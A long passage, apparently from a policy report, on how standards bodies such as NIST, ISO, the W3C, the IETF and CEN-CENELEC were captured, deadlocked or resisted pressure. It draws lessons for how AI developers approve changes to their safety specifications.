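The researchers tested two attacks and a mixture of the two. In a capture attack, malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions. In a flooding attack, they overwhelmed the committee with false claims that existing provisions were in dispute. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% of citizens malicious under capture, 65% under the mixture, and 80% under flooding. Beyond those shares, the success rate fell quickly. With 60% of citizens malicious under capture, 98% of provisions in the typical run were still harmless, but more than a quarter of runs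 failed.

Flooding did harm by delaying review. The committee could review only 20 items per round and ended with a backlog of 465 even when every citizen was honest. With flooding, the backlog averaged 2,737 across all proportions of malicious citizens. A developer that invites public objections therefore needs enough staff to answer them, or a flood of bad objections will crowd out the good ones.

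The division of seats mattered most. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, the median share of harmless provisions was zero when developers held a quarter of the seats, 58% when they held half, and 100% when they held three-quarters. But the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. With a real safety specification, the developer saves money or time when a constraint is removed, so an approval rule should not assume that the developer is honest.

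Beltoft and colleagues reported no runs with dishonest developers, but the effect can be estimated from their voting probabilities. Malicious members vote for harmful proposals, and against harmless ones, 95% of the time. If all 25 developers were malicious and every citizen were honest, a harmful proposal would get about 24 votes from the developers and four from citizens who misjudge it, more than the 25 it needs. About 93% of harmful proposals would pass, but only 17% of harmless ones. Since one proposal in twenty is harmful by mistake, about 23% of the adopted provisions would be harmful, more than twice the permitted share. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats would make this worse.

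The same researchers make a more useful suggestion about recording disagreement, which is to label each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious objections left. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open, for example because two countries' laws conflict. For a contested provision, the document includes both the main wording and the minority's alternative, and notes who supports the alternative and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values, since evidence could settle a dispute about facts.

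An auditor could check these records for signs of capture, such as safety researchers supporting the losing version in ten consecutive revisions. The auditor could not see that pattern in a document that keeps only the winning text. The committee that drafts the main text would also draft the alternatives, so that a rival body could not write the minority's case badly.

Two adjustments would make the labels safer for constraints. Beltoft and colleagues give the minority wording the same standing as the main text, which could let a developer choose whichever is looser. They avoid this for hard constraints by treating them as settled, but people disagree about where such constraints should begin and end. Recording the disagreement and applying the stricter wording until it is resolved would be better. An underdetermined provision should also name who will settle the open question, because otherwise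 the developer will settle it by default.

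## How standards bodies were captured or deadlocked

A standards body can follow its approval procedure exactly and still adopt a harmful standard, or spend years adopting nothing. Sometimes the cause is capture, in which a party the rules are meant to constrain gains control of the process. This has happened in several well-documented cases, and a European committee that writes AI standards is now under similar pressure.

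### A random-number generator with a possible hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. It usually computes a long series of random-looking numbers from a small secret value called the state. Anyone who learns the state can compute the rest of the series and the keys made from it. In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that approved four methods for generating these numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

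This generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Software can quickly multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round, the generator does three things:

1. It multiplies P by the secret state and takes a number *r* from the result.
2. It outputs most of the first coordinate of *r*Q, leaving out 16 bits.
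3. It takes its next state from *r*P.

In August 2007, two Microsoft engineers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that some number *e* must satisfy *e*Q = P. Someone who knew *e* could take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to recover *r*Q, and multiply it by *e*. The result, *e* × *r*Q = *r* × *e*Q = *r*P, reveals the next state and every number after it. An attacker would need only 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*.

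Finding *e* from P and Q is practically impossible, but a designer can easily choose *e* first and calculate Q to match. The standard gave a value for Q without explaining where it came from. Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse anyone of having kept *e*.

NIST had earlier warnings. In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a contractor working on the draft where Q came from. The contractor replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way others could check, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this in public. The generator was also about a thousand times slower than the others. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* reports that researchers had shown in early 2006 that its output was slightly biased. NIST approved the generator anyway, with an optional procedure for people who wanted to generate their own Q.

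The 2006 version of NIST's standard let users mix extra data into the generator's state, which happened to block the attack. In March 2007, NIST made a small amendment that added a step to each round of use, and the attack worked again if the attacker could guess the extra data. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA had noticed the extra data blocked the attack and persuaded NIST, which was unaware of this protection, to make the change. It offers no proof, and asks NIST to publish the history of the edit.

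In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014, more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

The process failed at technical review, where NIST relied on the NSA's expertise to judge a design that the NSA had supplied. In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014), Kelsey acknowledged many reasons why NIST should have rejected or modified the design. An advisory committee concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted" (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*).

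NIST said in its defence in 2013 that its process was transparent and that it wouldn't weaken a standard at another agency's request. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) explains that the law also required NIST to work with the NSA. The NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that it was "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting the suspect standard after researchers found the possible trapdoor, but he didn't say that the agency had planted one.

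The damage is hard to measure. Route Fifty counted 66 of 401 products tested successfully against the standard that included the generator, and six that offered only that generator. But the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used toolkit in 2004. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products.

### Office Open XML and the late arrivals

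NIST had too few people who could challenge the NSA. The weakness at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was its rules, which let Microsoft's supporters join just before a vote, so having plenty of people who could challenge the company was not enough.

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the format of Microsoft's .docx and .xlsx files. Governments had begun to prefer open standards, and in 2006 ISO approved a rival, the OpenDocument Format. That December, the industry association Ecma International approved OOXML and submitted it to ISO and its sister body, the IEC, for fast-track adoption. National standards bodies had five months to vote on about 6,000 pages.

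To pass, OOXML had to be approved by at least two-thirds of the participating members and rejected by no more than a quarter of all voting countries, not counting abstentions in either case. A country could become a participating member at short notice. About ten did so shortly before the ballot closed in September 2007, and most of them voted yes.

The same thing happened in Sweden's national body. More than twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, paid to join its working group just before the meeting on 27 August, and the group voted 25 to 6 in favour. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft confirmed this, but said the employee had broken company policy and that it had told the partners to disregard the offer. The Swedish body annulled the vote only because one company had voted more than once, since its rules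 allowed companies to join on the last day. There was no time to vote again, so Sweden abstained.

Packing a committee can defeat even a high voting threshold. If ten members are split five to five on a proposal, its supporters need only five recruits to reach two-thirds. Some recruits also disrupt the committee's later work. That autumn, the ISO subcommittee for document formats couldn't complete several unrelated ballots because many of its new members had stopped voting.

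The recruits weren't enough at first. Only 17 of the 32 participating members that took a side voted yes, and 26% of all votes were against. Countries could change their votes after a meeting in Geneva in February 2008, where delegates had five days to deal with about a thousand proposed changes and approved most of them without discussion. Norway's standards body switched to yes, although most of its expert committee objected. By the end of March, 24 of 32 participating members were in favour, only 14% of all votes were against, and OOXML passed.

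Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. One of their complaints was that members had voted without enough time to review the final revisions, or without seeing them at all (Mackie, 2008, *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*). ISO and the IEC would set up a panel to consider an appeal only if two-thirds of the members of their management boards agreed. In comments sent with the ballot paper, the two organisations' chief executives advised against going further (Groklaw, 2008). None of the appeals reached two-thirds, so no panel examined them. ISO and the IEC announced the result on 15 August without explaining why the complaints had not convinced the boards. Within weeks, six members were publicly questioning ISO's relevance (InternetNews, 2008, *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision*).

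Microsoft argued that it had as much right as anyone to encourage its partners to take part, and that IBM, which backed the rival format, had led the campaign against OOXML. IBM had lobbied hard, and packing can't explain the whole result, since the first ballot failed despite it. But when a body lets people join and vote on the same day, nobody can tell whether a majority reflects the merits of a proposal or one side's recruiting effort.

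### Encrypted Media Extensions and the refused covenant

In 2017 the W3C standardised Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption module in the browser. It left the module itself to the companies that make it. People still disagree about whether the W3C was captured or simply made a decision that a minority disliked.

The argument was about who could examine those modules without legal risk. In the United States and many other countries, bypassing a digital lock can be illegal even for a lawful purpose, so a researcher who reports a security flaw in a module may risk a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed a covenant under which members would promise not to use these laws against people doing legitimate work, such as security research or making video accessible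 to disabled people.

The W3C let work on EME continue without the covenant. In a post on security research and consensus, it explained that an "overwhelming majority of participants" had rejected the idea. EFF objected in its later appeal that nobody had put the question to the W3C's membership. Both statements can be true if the "participants" were the people working on EME, many of whose employers made browsers or sold video.

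When W3C members voted on publishing EME in March 2017, dozens, including the German National Library and Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, opposed publishing it without some protection. EFF reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another member, then suggested a much narrower covenant that would protect only researchers who revealed leaks of private data. This failed too. In July, Tim Berners-Lee overruled the objections, as the W3C's process then allowed him to.

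EFF gathered enough support to force the first membership appeal in the W3C's history. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted to overturn it, and 20 abstained. In its resignation letter, quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017), EFF put the majority at 58.4%, which counts the abstentions; without them, it was 65%. EFF said the W3C had abandoned its tradition of consensus and compromise.

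Supporters of EME had a good case. Viewers already watched protected films through plug-ins, which had a poor security record, and the studios would have kept using copy protection whatever the W3C decided. The W3C (2017) said EME would improve privacy, security and accessibility. The objectors were given a hearing and a ruling, then lost a vote of the whole membership by a clear margin.

But the IETF's test of rough consensus would also have required addressing the legal risk to researchers, and it is doubtful that anyone had. The W3C encouraged companies to adopt voluntary policies for handling reports of security flaws, but a company could abandon its policy whenever a report embarrassed it. Most of the researchers at risk had no vote, while several of the companies that might sue them did. The W3C also kept individual votes confidential, so outsiders couldn't see how far the majority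 depended on those companies. On the public evidence, the W3C's decision was legitimate and did not amount to capture, but the process gave too little weight to the people the decision put at risk.

### Do Not Track and the word "tracking"

The W3C reached a decision on EME, but it never settled what websites should do about Do Not Track, a browser signal that the user doesn't want to be tracked. The signal was simple, and browsers adopted it quickly. Internet Explorer and Safari supported it by April 2011 and Chrome by November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site.

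A W3C working group formed in September 2011 to write two documents, one defining the Do Not Track signal and the other stating what a website had to do when it received the signal. Privacy advocates and advertisers in effect meant different things by "tracking". The advocates wanted sites to stop collecting data about people's browsing across the web, with narrow exceptions. The advertisers were willing to stop using the data to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research.

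In 2012, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default didn't express a user's choice, so they didn't have to respect it. The W3C working group writing the standard now had to decide what counted as a user's request not to be tracked, as well as what that request meant.

In 2013, one of the chairs of the W3C's Do Not Track group left, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main advertising coalition, left too. The alliance said that after two years of good-faith effort it no longer believed the group could produce a workable standard, and it continued with its own opt-out scheme. The W3C's chief executive still promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. When the chairs polled the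 group on whether to continue, some privacy advocates joined advertisers in wanting to stop. Microsoft wanted to go on, and two of the three chairs preferred to finish a basic tool before returning to the harder issues, according to Consumer Watchdog.

The group eventually agreed on a definition, which covered collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and using that data outside the context it came from. In August 2015, the document on the signal reached the stage at which the W3C invites companies to implement it, and the document on compliance followed in April 2016. But by then the advertisers had left. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 for lack of adoption.

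In the final version of *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, its document on the Do Not Track signal, the W3C explained that there had not been "sufficient deployment" to go further. All the major browsers could send the signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But hardly any of the companies that received it had changed what they did. A few, such as Twitter and Pinterest, had promised to honour it, but *The End of Do Not Track* points out that without a standard they were making up their own rules.

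Do Not Track failed without anyone voting to abandon it. The standards group started to draft obligations before it agreed on what they applied to, and it had no deadline after which someone else would decide. Advertisers could keep collecting data while the argument lasted, so delay did them little harm. They may have sincerely believed that the stricter proposals would ruin free websites, but the delay had the same effect either way. A safety framework that requires "acceptable" risk without defining it can fail in the same way, because the developer can go on releasing models while its staff debate the definition.

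### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Many of the committee's experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

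The two organisations don't publish a list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
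| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and relied on what people said about themselves. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the real membership at more than 200. The Commission agreed that industry members were the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

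A year later, in February 2026, the European Commission reported a different mix of experts. Replying to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have used different categories. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations, but some consultants might call themselves independent. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

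Headcounts also don't fully show who has influence. Experts draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on it, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same manager. This is similar to the packing that happened with OOXML, but harder to detect because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Four EU-funded organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions can take part in the discussions but cannot vote.

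Even so, the outcome of the committee's first major dispute doesn't suggest capture. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited, as its standard for quality management. The Commission ruled it out because it dealt with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard in a working group led by the small-business organisation.

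CEN and CENELEC published the resulting standard, EN 18286, in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's recognition took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Unlike NIST, JTC 21 had a reviewer, the Commission, that could assess the main expert's proposal and reject it.

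The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 caused a delay of more than a year, and other standards also fell behind schedule. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays, but they offered no proof. A presentation to the Council of the EU gave other reasons, including that the subject was difficult and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

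To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if it had passed an earlier round of public comment and national voting. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved objected to this departure from consensus, which the two organisations called "exceptional". A small group can break a deadlock, but it is also easier to capture, and outsiders cannot see whom its members work for.

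The following month, the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a trade union confederation. The proposal was understandable, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without detailed guidance, but it would also have given companies that disliked the rules a reason to hold up the standards. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

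Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman that the process was secretive and unbalanced. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI companies, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a fair argument against excluding people who have conflicts of interest, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts.

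The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, because the Commission monitors the work and reviews each standard before recognising it. But she encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Karen Yeung and a colleague go further in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission itself to take charge of standards for politically contested digital products.

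The public evidence shows heavy corporate influence but doesn't establish capture. Publishing the names of the experts' employers and clients would make it much easier to tell the two apart, and would take far less effort than replacing the committee.

### Signs to look for in an AI developer's process

An AI developer's process for revising its safety specifications can fail in the same ways.

| Case | What failed | Sign at the time | Matching risk for an AI developer |
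|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NIST couldn't independently judge the NSA's design | Nobody would explain where Q came from | The team that wants to release a model supplies the only evidence for raising a threshold, and reviewers can't repeat its tests |
| Office Open XML | New members could vote at once | Many members joined just before the ballot | The chief executive appoints new members to the safety council shortly before it votes on a loosening |
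| Encrypted Media Extensions (disputed) | The people at risk had little say | A majority outvoted a specific objection that nobody had resolved | The council outvotes a security engineer without answering the engineer's objection |
| Do Not Track | The group had no deadline for defining its main term | Two years of drafting produced no agreed meaning of "tracking" | The company keeps releasing models while it debates what "acceptable risk" means |
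| JTC 21 (capture not shown) | Outsiders can't see whom the experts work for | Official accounts of the membership conflict | The company reports that "stakeholders" approved a change but doesn't say who they were or who objected |

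## How standards bodies resisted pressure

A committee can refuse a request more easily if it has already said publicly what it won't do and why. The IETF had published three such statements about surveillance by 2016, when banks and other large companies asked it to keep the web's main encryption protocol easy to monitor.

### Principles written before the dispute

In the 1990s, governments restricted exports of encryption software, limited the length of keys, or wanted the state or a third party to hold copies of private keys (key escrow). The IAB and IESG (1996), the IETF's architecture board and steering group, opposed all of these policies in RFC 1984. Their reasons were mostly technical. A store of other people's keys is a new target for attackers, and if one government can break a weak code, so can others. Escrow also fails between countries that distrust each other, since neither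 wants the other to hold its keys.

A few years later, an IETF group drafting standards for internet telephony asked whether to include wiretapping features. Telephone companies were used to building these into their equipment, often because the law required it. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list about the question, and 29 spoke at a general meeting. Few strongly supported the idea, though many abstained in a show of hands.

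In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) decided "not to consider requirements for wiretapping" in its standards work. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its participants disagreed. It gave reasons for refusing that people on both sides could accept: laws differ between countries, a hidden listening function makes a protocol more complex and so less secure even when nobody uses it, and people tend to find new uses for a tool whatever its designers intended.

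The IETF defined wiretapping narrowly, as targeted interception that neither the sender nor any recipient knows about, which excluded random monitoring of a large population. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed surveillance on that scale. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) then recorded the IETF's consensus that protocol designers should treat such surveillance as an attack and mitigate it where possible. The term "attack" applies regardless of motive, because a protocol can't block a criminal from using a technique while allowing a well-meaning company to use it.

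The IETF could withdraw these statements, and they don't bind anyone outside it. They work by shifting the burden of argument. Under RFC 7258, specification writers need a good answer if asked how they considered pervasive monitoring. Cisco published its own design for lawful interception as an RFC, which let other people look for flaws in it. The IESG added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why the IETF doesn't standardise such designs, so it didn't have to repeat the debate.

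In 2015, when governments were again discussing mandatory escrow, the IESG raised RFC 1984 from an informational document to a Best Current Practice. According to the IESG's *Document Action*, participants considered revising the text but kept it as written, partly to show that the IETF's position hadn't changed.

An AI developer could easily copy this. While nobody is asking for an exception, it could publish a rule that it will not loosen a core constraint to suit a particular customer or government, and explain why. The rule should itself be a core constraint, which needs an outside body's consent to loosen, so that the company can't withdraw it on its own when under pressure.

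### What data-centre operators asked for

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts web connections and much other internet traffic. In older versions, a server could use one long-lived private key to set up every connection. Many companies copied that key to monitoring devices in their data centres so that staff could decrypt the traffic and investigate faults, fraud and intrusions. Anyone who stole the key could also decrypt the traffic, even if it had been recorded years earlier.

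*Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* (Alashwali, Szalachowski and Martin) defines forward secrecy as a guarantee that someone who obtains a long-term private key still can't recover the keys to past sessions. The designers of TLS 1.3 decided to offer only methods that provide it, chiefly ephemeral Diffie-Hellman. The client picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, and the server picks *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. The arithmetic makes it infeasible to work out *a* or *b* from what was sent. Each side can combine its own secret with the value it received to calculate *g*ᵃᵇ, from which they derive the session's keys. They discard *a* and *b* afterwards, so nobody can steal them later.

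*TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016) asked the IETF's TLS working group to help standardise a way for companies to keep monitoring their traffic. *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, July 2017) proposed one. The server would use the same secret *b* for every connection and share it with the monitoring devices, which could then calculate *g*ᵃᵇ from the *g*ᵃ they saw in the traffic. Browsers wouldn't need any changes. The proposal acknowledged that this was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties", because anyone who stole *b* could decrypt every recorded session that had used it.

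The operators had practical reasons for wanting this. Exporting the temporary keys would mean managing billions of them, decrypting the traffic at intermediate points would add cost and delay, and programmers can't predict every fault they will need to log. EFF replied that a company that controls its servers can record data there and leave out passwords. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view on the IETF's blog, conceded the more serious objection, that nothing technical would confine the method to data centres. A public website could adopt it by mistake or under a government order, and its visitors' browsers would detect only an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection.

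The IETF's earlier statements didn't settle the matter. The proposal didn't count as wiretapping under RFC 2804, because the company receiving the traffic knew it was being copied. RFC 7258's argument that motive is irrelevant fits better, because a static key works equally well for a bank's fraud team and a spy agency. But RFC 7258 also rules out making networks unmanageable, which was close to what the operators feared.

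### How the working group refused

At a meeting in Prague that July, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on the problem. Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split. He thought more people might accept a method that also required the client's consent, and in October *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed one.

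The chairs put the new draft on the agenda for London in March 2018. Farrell (2018), in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted*, objected that nothing had changed since Prague and asked whether the chairs would let people raise the same topic forever. He also called "visibility" a euphemism. Someone replied on the chairs' behalf that the Prague meeting hadn't agreed to stop the discussion either.

According to the London minutes of the IETF (2018), participants learned that more than one party could receive the keys, and that a client might not know which parties had them. One speaker warned that governments could force operators to hand over keys. Kathleen Moriarty suggested limiting the method to connections between servers inside a data centre, but its supporters declined because some companies had clients outside the data centre. This weakened their case, since the original proposal had excluded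 traffic over the external internet. The chairs then asked participants to hum for or against adopting the draft and found "no consensus to adopt".

In Prague, an even split in the room was enough to hold up the change, because under rough consensus the existing design stands until the group agrees to alter it. An AI developer's rules can instead let a change pass despite a tie, as on Anthropic's board, where the chief executive has a casting vote.

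### The request moves to ETSI

BITS, a financial industry group that had argued for monitoring at the IETF, took the idea to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. In October 2018, ETSI published "enterprise TLS", or eTLS, a variant of TLS 1.3 with a static key. ETSI (2018) argued that data centres needed it to detect attacks and meet legal obligations, and that without it companies might go back to older, less secure protocols. The server's certificate would include a notice to users about the monitoring, but Popov (2018) pointed out that the specification let operators omit it in "some essential circumstances".

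The IETF couldn't stop ETSI, but it objected to ETSI's use of the name "TLS". In December 2018, its security directors complained that ETSI had used the name after saying in 2017 that it didn't plan to. They wrote that replacing the temporary key with a static one "suffices to violate the design and operational assumptions of TLS 1.3" (IETF, 2018). ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security. In February 2019, a public catalogue of security flaws listed the protocol itself because it lacks forward secrecy for each session (OpenCVE, *CVE-2019-9191*, 2019). Supporters still promoted it, and in *TLS 1.3 Operational Challenges*, Fenter (2020) presented ETSI's version to NIST as the proposed solution.

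The IETF's refusal kept the weaker method out of the main standard, which matters because most people use the default. Anyone who still wanted the method had to adopt it under another name, with a public warning attached. But the refusal also led the method's supporters to take their request to another forum.

Sponsors of a rejected change can also try another route inside an AI company. If the safety council refuses to loosen a constraint, the sponsor can ask the team that writes system messages for an exception, put one in a customer's contract, or move the subject to a companion document with an easier approval rule. A developer can guard against this by stating that its constraints apply regardless of which team or document grants the exception. It should also keep a list of refused proposals so that other teams recognise them if they return. An internal exception is harder to catch than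 eTLS was, because ETSI had to publish its specification for anyone to use it.

### Limits on one employer

Written principles are of little use if one company controls the people who apply them. PEP 13 allows no more than two members of Python's steering council to share an employer. If three election winners share an employer, the lowest-placed of them loses the seat to the next candidate. If a job change during a term breaks the limit, a member has to resign.

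The IETF applies a similar limit to the people who choose its leaders. Under RFC 8713, a nominating committee with ten voting members fills seats on the steering group and the architecture board. The committee's chair draws the ten at random from volunteers who meet a participation requirement, using a method that others can check, and no more than two may have the same primary affiliation. Without the limit, a company that supplied 30% of a large pool of volunteers would have about a 62% chance of getting three or more seats and a 5% chance of getting a majority.

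An AI company can't apply this employer limit to an internal council, because all the members have the same employer. It could limit how many come from the teams that build and sell models, which would stop one department from dominating, but all the members would still answer to the same chief executive. An employer limit works only if most of the members come from outside. It should also count anyone who receives consulting fees or grants from the company as an employee, or the company could fill the outside seats with people who depend on its money.

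### NIST's reforms

NIST relied on the NSA to judge Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA itself had designed. After the resulting controversy, NIST set out a reformed process in NISTIR 7977, published in 2016. Its principles include transparency, openness, balance and integrity. NIST promises to invite public comments on drafts and to review its cryptographic standards regularly, but it still consults the NSA, as the law requires.

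In May 2026, NIST asked for comments on its guide to using TLS as part of a review, and it published the ones it received. In November, NIST (2026) listed its planned changes, which include deprecating or forbidding static key exchange in TLS 1.2. NIST, which Fenter had approached in 2020, is therefore moving away from static keys, at least in the older protocol.

NIST faced a harder test in December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some encryption already in use. The NSA and two other government offices announced this on 2 December, saying there was no immediate, widespread threat. The next day, NIST posted a statement that named no algorithms and wasn't linked from its home page. Officials may have good reason to withhold details until people have fixed a flaw. But the most useful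 technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, so outsiders were again relying on the agency whose influence had prompted the reforms.

An AI developer could easily adopt public drafts, published comments and scheduled reviews. Independent expertise is harder to arrange, because reviewers need enough staff, computing power and access to the model to repeat the release team's tests.

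### The dispute over ML-KEM

An argument about quantum computers also tested open participation and public archives. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, and attackers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later. ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that NIST standardised in August 2024, should resist such a computer. Because it is newer and less tested, many engineers prefer a hybrid that combines it with the older method, so an attacker has to break both. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026) approved a hybrid for TLS in February. The argument is about a separate draft that lets TLS use ML-KEM alone.

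Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone breaks ML-KEM while a recorded conversation is still sensitive, and a 40% chance that someone breaks the older method in that time. If these are independent, the chance of exposure is 5% with ML-KEM alone and 2% with the hybrid. The figures are invented, but they show how adding the older method can reduce the risk even if it will probably be broken eventually.

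Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who also challenged the IETF's merged process rules, has opposed the draft since the working group adopted it in April 2025. Thirty people took part in that decision, with 23 in favour and six against. Bernstein denies that this was consensus. In a complaint on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), he asked for an official correction and for the IETF to undo the adoption. He also suspects NSA influence. *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) lists an earlier post containing the question, "Can an attacker simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography?"

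Supporters reply that nobody has to use ML-KEM alone, that it needs smaller messages than the hybrid, and that products already include it. Some government purchasing rules call for it, and mobile and wireless standards bodies want a stable document to cite. One participant suggested keeping it from users until someone had demonstrated a powerful quantum computer. Deirdre Connolly, who wrote the original draft, answered that waiting would not protect traffic that attackers are recording now. Kobeissi (2026) pointed out that the hybrid also protects that traffic.

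Bernstein's appeals failed. In its reply to his *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no process failures by its security directors and declined to rule directly on the adoption. He appealed again, and a further review of the adoption call also found rough consensus. He repeated the complaint in January 2026 in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026). The architecture board denied his latest appeal in June.

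Objectors had more success in delaying publication. In December, co-chair Salowey (2025) reported in *WG Last Call* that the group had no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. A second call for comments followed. Andrew (2026) urged people to oppose the draft in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. He put the result at 22 to 21 against publication and complained that an NSA employee had posted to the list for the first time to support the draft. Someone else in the thread replied that the IETF doesn't vote, that the employee regularly attended its meetings, and that the chairs could ignore people who joined only to object.

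The chairs held a third call, and on 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses. Salowey replied that the mail was public and that the chairs would not release a more detailed analysis.

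Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but rightly criticises the chairs for giving a figure without explaining it. The cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote in July that the group had addressed none of her objections. Under rough consensus, it would have been more useful for the chairs to explain why they considered each objection answered than to give a count.

The objectors did get some changes. The draft now includes an explanation that its "N" in the "recommended" column of the public registry means the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable, and a warning about random numbers that cites research on exploiting Dual_EC_DRBG. ML-KEM alone would appear in an informational RFC, while the hybrid is on the standards track and marked as recommended. After the working group approved the draft, the IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments from the whole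 IETF until 13 August, before the IESG's own decision.

None of this shows that the NSA captured the process, since other standards bodies also supported the draft and the hybrid remains the recommended choice. But the case for a second layer has become easier to understand, because it is safer not to depend on one method alone when outsiders can't judge how secure it is. Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the family that includes ML-KEM, on 30 November, and officials haven't said which algorithms the private discoveries affect.

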